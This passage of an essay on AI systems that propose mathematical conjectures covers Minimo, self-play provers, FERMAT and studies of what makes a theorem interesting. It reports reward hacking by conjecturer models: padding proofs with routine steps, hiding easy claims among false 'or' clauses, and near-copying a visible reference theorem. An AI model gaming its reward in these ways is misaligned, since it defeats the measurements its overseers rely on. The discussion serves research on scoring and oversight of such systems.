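Minimo's conjectures did get harder, mostly by getting longer. One early conjecture in group theory was e = e, where e is the operation that does nothing. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

In words, if undoing g twice changes nothing, then doing nothing twice is the same as doing nothing three times and then undoing g twice. The proof takes nine steps and would not interest readers.

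The difficulty formula helps explain this. Six routine steps, each with probability 1/2, have a combined probability of 1/64. A proof whose only surprising step has probability 1/50 counts as easier, even though that step might be a new idea. A model can therefore raise the measured difficulty of its conjectures by proposing ones that take more routine steps to prove.

Another cause, according to Poesia and colleagues, is that Minimo never adds the theorems it proves to its library. Without lemmas and new definitions, a deep result has no short statement or proof. The later project *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* addresses this by saving useful theorems and reusing them in proofs. Starting from axioms alone, its agent found tens of thousands of theorems, which helped language models prove other results. Usefulness in later proofs is a better standard than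 length, although it still favours basic facts over discoveries.

The Self-play Theorem Prover's conjectures look more like human mathematics, but they are not very interesting. One of three examples that Dong and Ma chose to show the conjectures' quality is a lower bound for (1 + x)²ⁿ when x is between 0 and 1. This bound is weaker than 1 + 2nx, which students learn as Bernoulli's inequality. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that the prover's conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied.

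Longer training makes the problem worse. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a conjecturer to write easier versions of those problems, from a fixed set of 3,323, that the solver had not yet solved. When the reward depended only on difficulty, more than 80% of the conjectures eventually had conclusions made up of several claims joined by "or". Such a conclusion is true if any one of its claims is true, so the conjecturer can hide an easy claim among false ones. The solver often fails because it has to guess which claim to prove, and it learns little when it succeeds.

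Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third role, the Guide, a language model that scores each conjecture for relevance and clarity. The reward becomes

reward = (1 − s) × Guide's score,

and it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The table uses invented Guide scores and eight attempts per conjecture.

| Conjecture | Successes | 1 − s | Guide's score | Reward |
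|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and relevant | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A tangle of "or" clauses | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| Relevant but never proved | 0 of 8 | Not used | 0.9 | 0 |

With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to that of the original problems. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the original problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts at each. But people set the Guide's standards. After a long trial run, the researchers read the conjectures and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found.

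A more sophisticated reward can fail differently, by encouraging copying. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a conjecture when learning from its proof would change the solver in nearly the same direction as learning from the proof of a known theorem. The conjecturer could see that theorem, and copying it was the simplest way to earn the reward. By the 75th round, 96% of eligible conjectures were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under a reward based only on difficulty, the share had fallen below 1%.

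The fix was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of symbols the two statements have in common, so an exact copy earns nothing. With this change, the system matched the difficulty reward's results using 40% less computing. People noticed the copying and the "or" clauses because both are easy to see and count, but a subtler fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Learning what mathematicians find interesting

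Researchers can try to learn rules for judging what is interesting instead of writing them by hand, as Lenat did. Tsoukalas and colleagues built FERMAT, an environment in which a program starts from a few definitions and builds new definitions and conjectures. A second program, the measure of interestingness, scores each new item to guide the first. The team used a language model to write many such measures, test them, and vary the best.

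Each measure guided a program for 60 seconds and earned one point for every item the program found from a set of 180 definitions and statements in a number theory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, the program found 4.4 items on average when it chose at random. It found 8.6 with the best of the older hand-written measures, which favours concepts that take few steps to build, and about 24 with the best learned measures.

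That is much better than chance, but still only 13% of the list. The program found powers and primes, which is roughly as far as AM got, but unlike AM it had learned what to pursue. It also rated equality far too highly, so it produced many empty statements. By the time it reached the primes, it had usually collected so much else that it could do little with them.

FERMAT takes its standard of interest from the textbook, so it rewards only rediscovery and would give a new concept no score, however brilliant. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) is limited as evidence in a similar way. Its system for conjecturing and proving rediscovered a research-level theorem, but the paper describes the statements it highlights as fairly natural to guess.

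In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested how well various scores could pick out the theorems that mathematicians single out, including those that Mathlib's contributors list as the main results of a file, those in lists such as Wiedijk's, and those with names. The test paired a theorem that people had listed as a main result with one from the same area that they had not, and measured how often a score ranked the listed one higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

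| Score | Correct, for main results |
|---|---|
| How much later theorems use it | 58% |
| Length of proof compared with statement | 69% |
| Depth of the chain of results beneath it | 73% |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 76% |
| All features available once the theorem is proved | 78% |
| Those features and the language model together | 81% |

Mathematicians tend to single out theorems that have short statements but long proofs, build on a deep chain of earlier results, and combine ideas from several fields. Their tastes also largely overlap. One shared set of weights kept at least 91% of the predictive signal for each way of singling out theorems in Mathlib, and it partly carried over to two other proof libraries. The number of later results that depend on a theorem added nothing to the prediction, which is further evidence against judging theorems by that count.

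The scores did much worse at two tasks that an exploring program would have to do. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of theorems that people had singled out, and removed the trivial ones. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features picked the original from its group 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. They also predicted the main definitions in Mathlib poorly, at 61%. People value definitions for what they later do with them, and a program cannot observe those uses when it decides which definition to pursue.

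### Whether interest can be another checkable target

Someone impressed by these results could argue that choosing a question is becoming a task like proving a theorem, because one program proposes the question, another scores it, and anyone can recompute the score. Mathematicians' choices are fairly predictable, so taste can be measured. An imperfect score can still be useful. Using learned measures, FERMAT found about five times as many textbook items as would be expected by chance, and even a rough ranking would help a mathematician with ten thousand conjectures to read.

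But recomputing a score confirms only that it was calculated correctly. A kernel checks exactly what a prover is supposed to show, whereas a high interest score is a prediction that people will find a conjecture interesting. That prediction is based on theorems that people had already thought worth writing down, and a program that searches for high scores will look far beyond them.

A program rewarded for long proofs of short statements could easily keep earning that reward by listing primes forever. The statement "the millionth prime is 15,485,863" is short, but a complete formal proof of it would be long, and the same is true of the primes that follow. A penalty for repetition would stop this trick, just as *CompassPlay* stopped the copying, but the program would then search for another.

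Even when a conjecturer isn't trained against the score, a small error rate can leave the selection mostly dull if interesting conjectures are rare. Similarly, a few faulty Erdős statements can account for most of a prover's successes. Suppose 1,000 of a million conjectures are interesting. If the score selects 90% of those and 1% of the dull ones, about 92% of the selection will be dull. Training a conjecturer on that selection would mainly teach it to write dull conjectures that the score wrongly rates as interesting.

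The best reply is that people can keep improving the score and better language models will make better judges. Bailey and colleagues' Guide held up for 200 rounds, but their system also had 3,323 problems that the Guide could not change, so the researchers could tell whether the conjectures were helping. Nobody has a comparable list of the interesting theorems that mathematicians have not thought of yet. If people must keep reading the output and correcting the score, they are still doing much of the choosing.

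The evidence therefore supports using a score to decide which conjectures to read first, but not using it as the only reward in a long training run. That conclusion could change if a conjecturer were trained for much longer against a learned score and still produced statements that mathematicians wanted to study.

Even a perfect way of scoring theorems would not settle when a program should stop. "Find ten theorems that score above 0.9" is a bounded goal, but "find interesting mathematics" resembles the search for larger primes, since there is always another theorem to find. Bailey and colleagues present this lack of a limit as an attraction of self-play, in which "in principle, nothing bounds" the learning.

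### Limits on time, number and subject

A time limit is the simplest way to stop such a program, and it works whether or not the score is any good. FERMAT's runs end after 60 seconds, and AM limited the time for each task. But some ideas depend on many earlier ones. FERMAT has to find the primes before it can develop much number theory, and a run that ends too early never reaches the ideas that come after them.

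Limiting the number of conjectures gives people fewer to read. Graffiti's filter does this automatically, and Dong and Ma allow no more new conjectures in each round than there are unproved problems in their set. But a program can still try many more candidates than it reports. If it reports the ten with the best scores, those are more likely to be overrated when it has tried a million candidates than when it has tried a hundred. The limit should therefore cover candidates too, although the program may then miss a rare good one.

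Restricting a program to one subject makes its output easier to judge, since a specialist can read it. It does not limit the amount of output, because a single subject contains infinitely many theorems. Its drawback, also the hardest to see, is that the program cannot find theorems whose proofs draw on several fields. Gangloff found that mathematicians favour such theorems.

A researcher could apply all three limits at once by asking for ten upper bounds on the domination number, from at most a thousand candidates, after one day on one computer. That job has a definite end and would probably produce something a graph theorist could use. But AM started with sets, and it would never have reached the primes if Lenat had restricted it to them.
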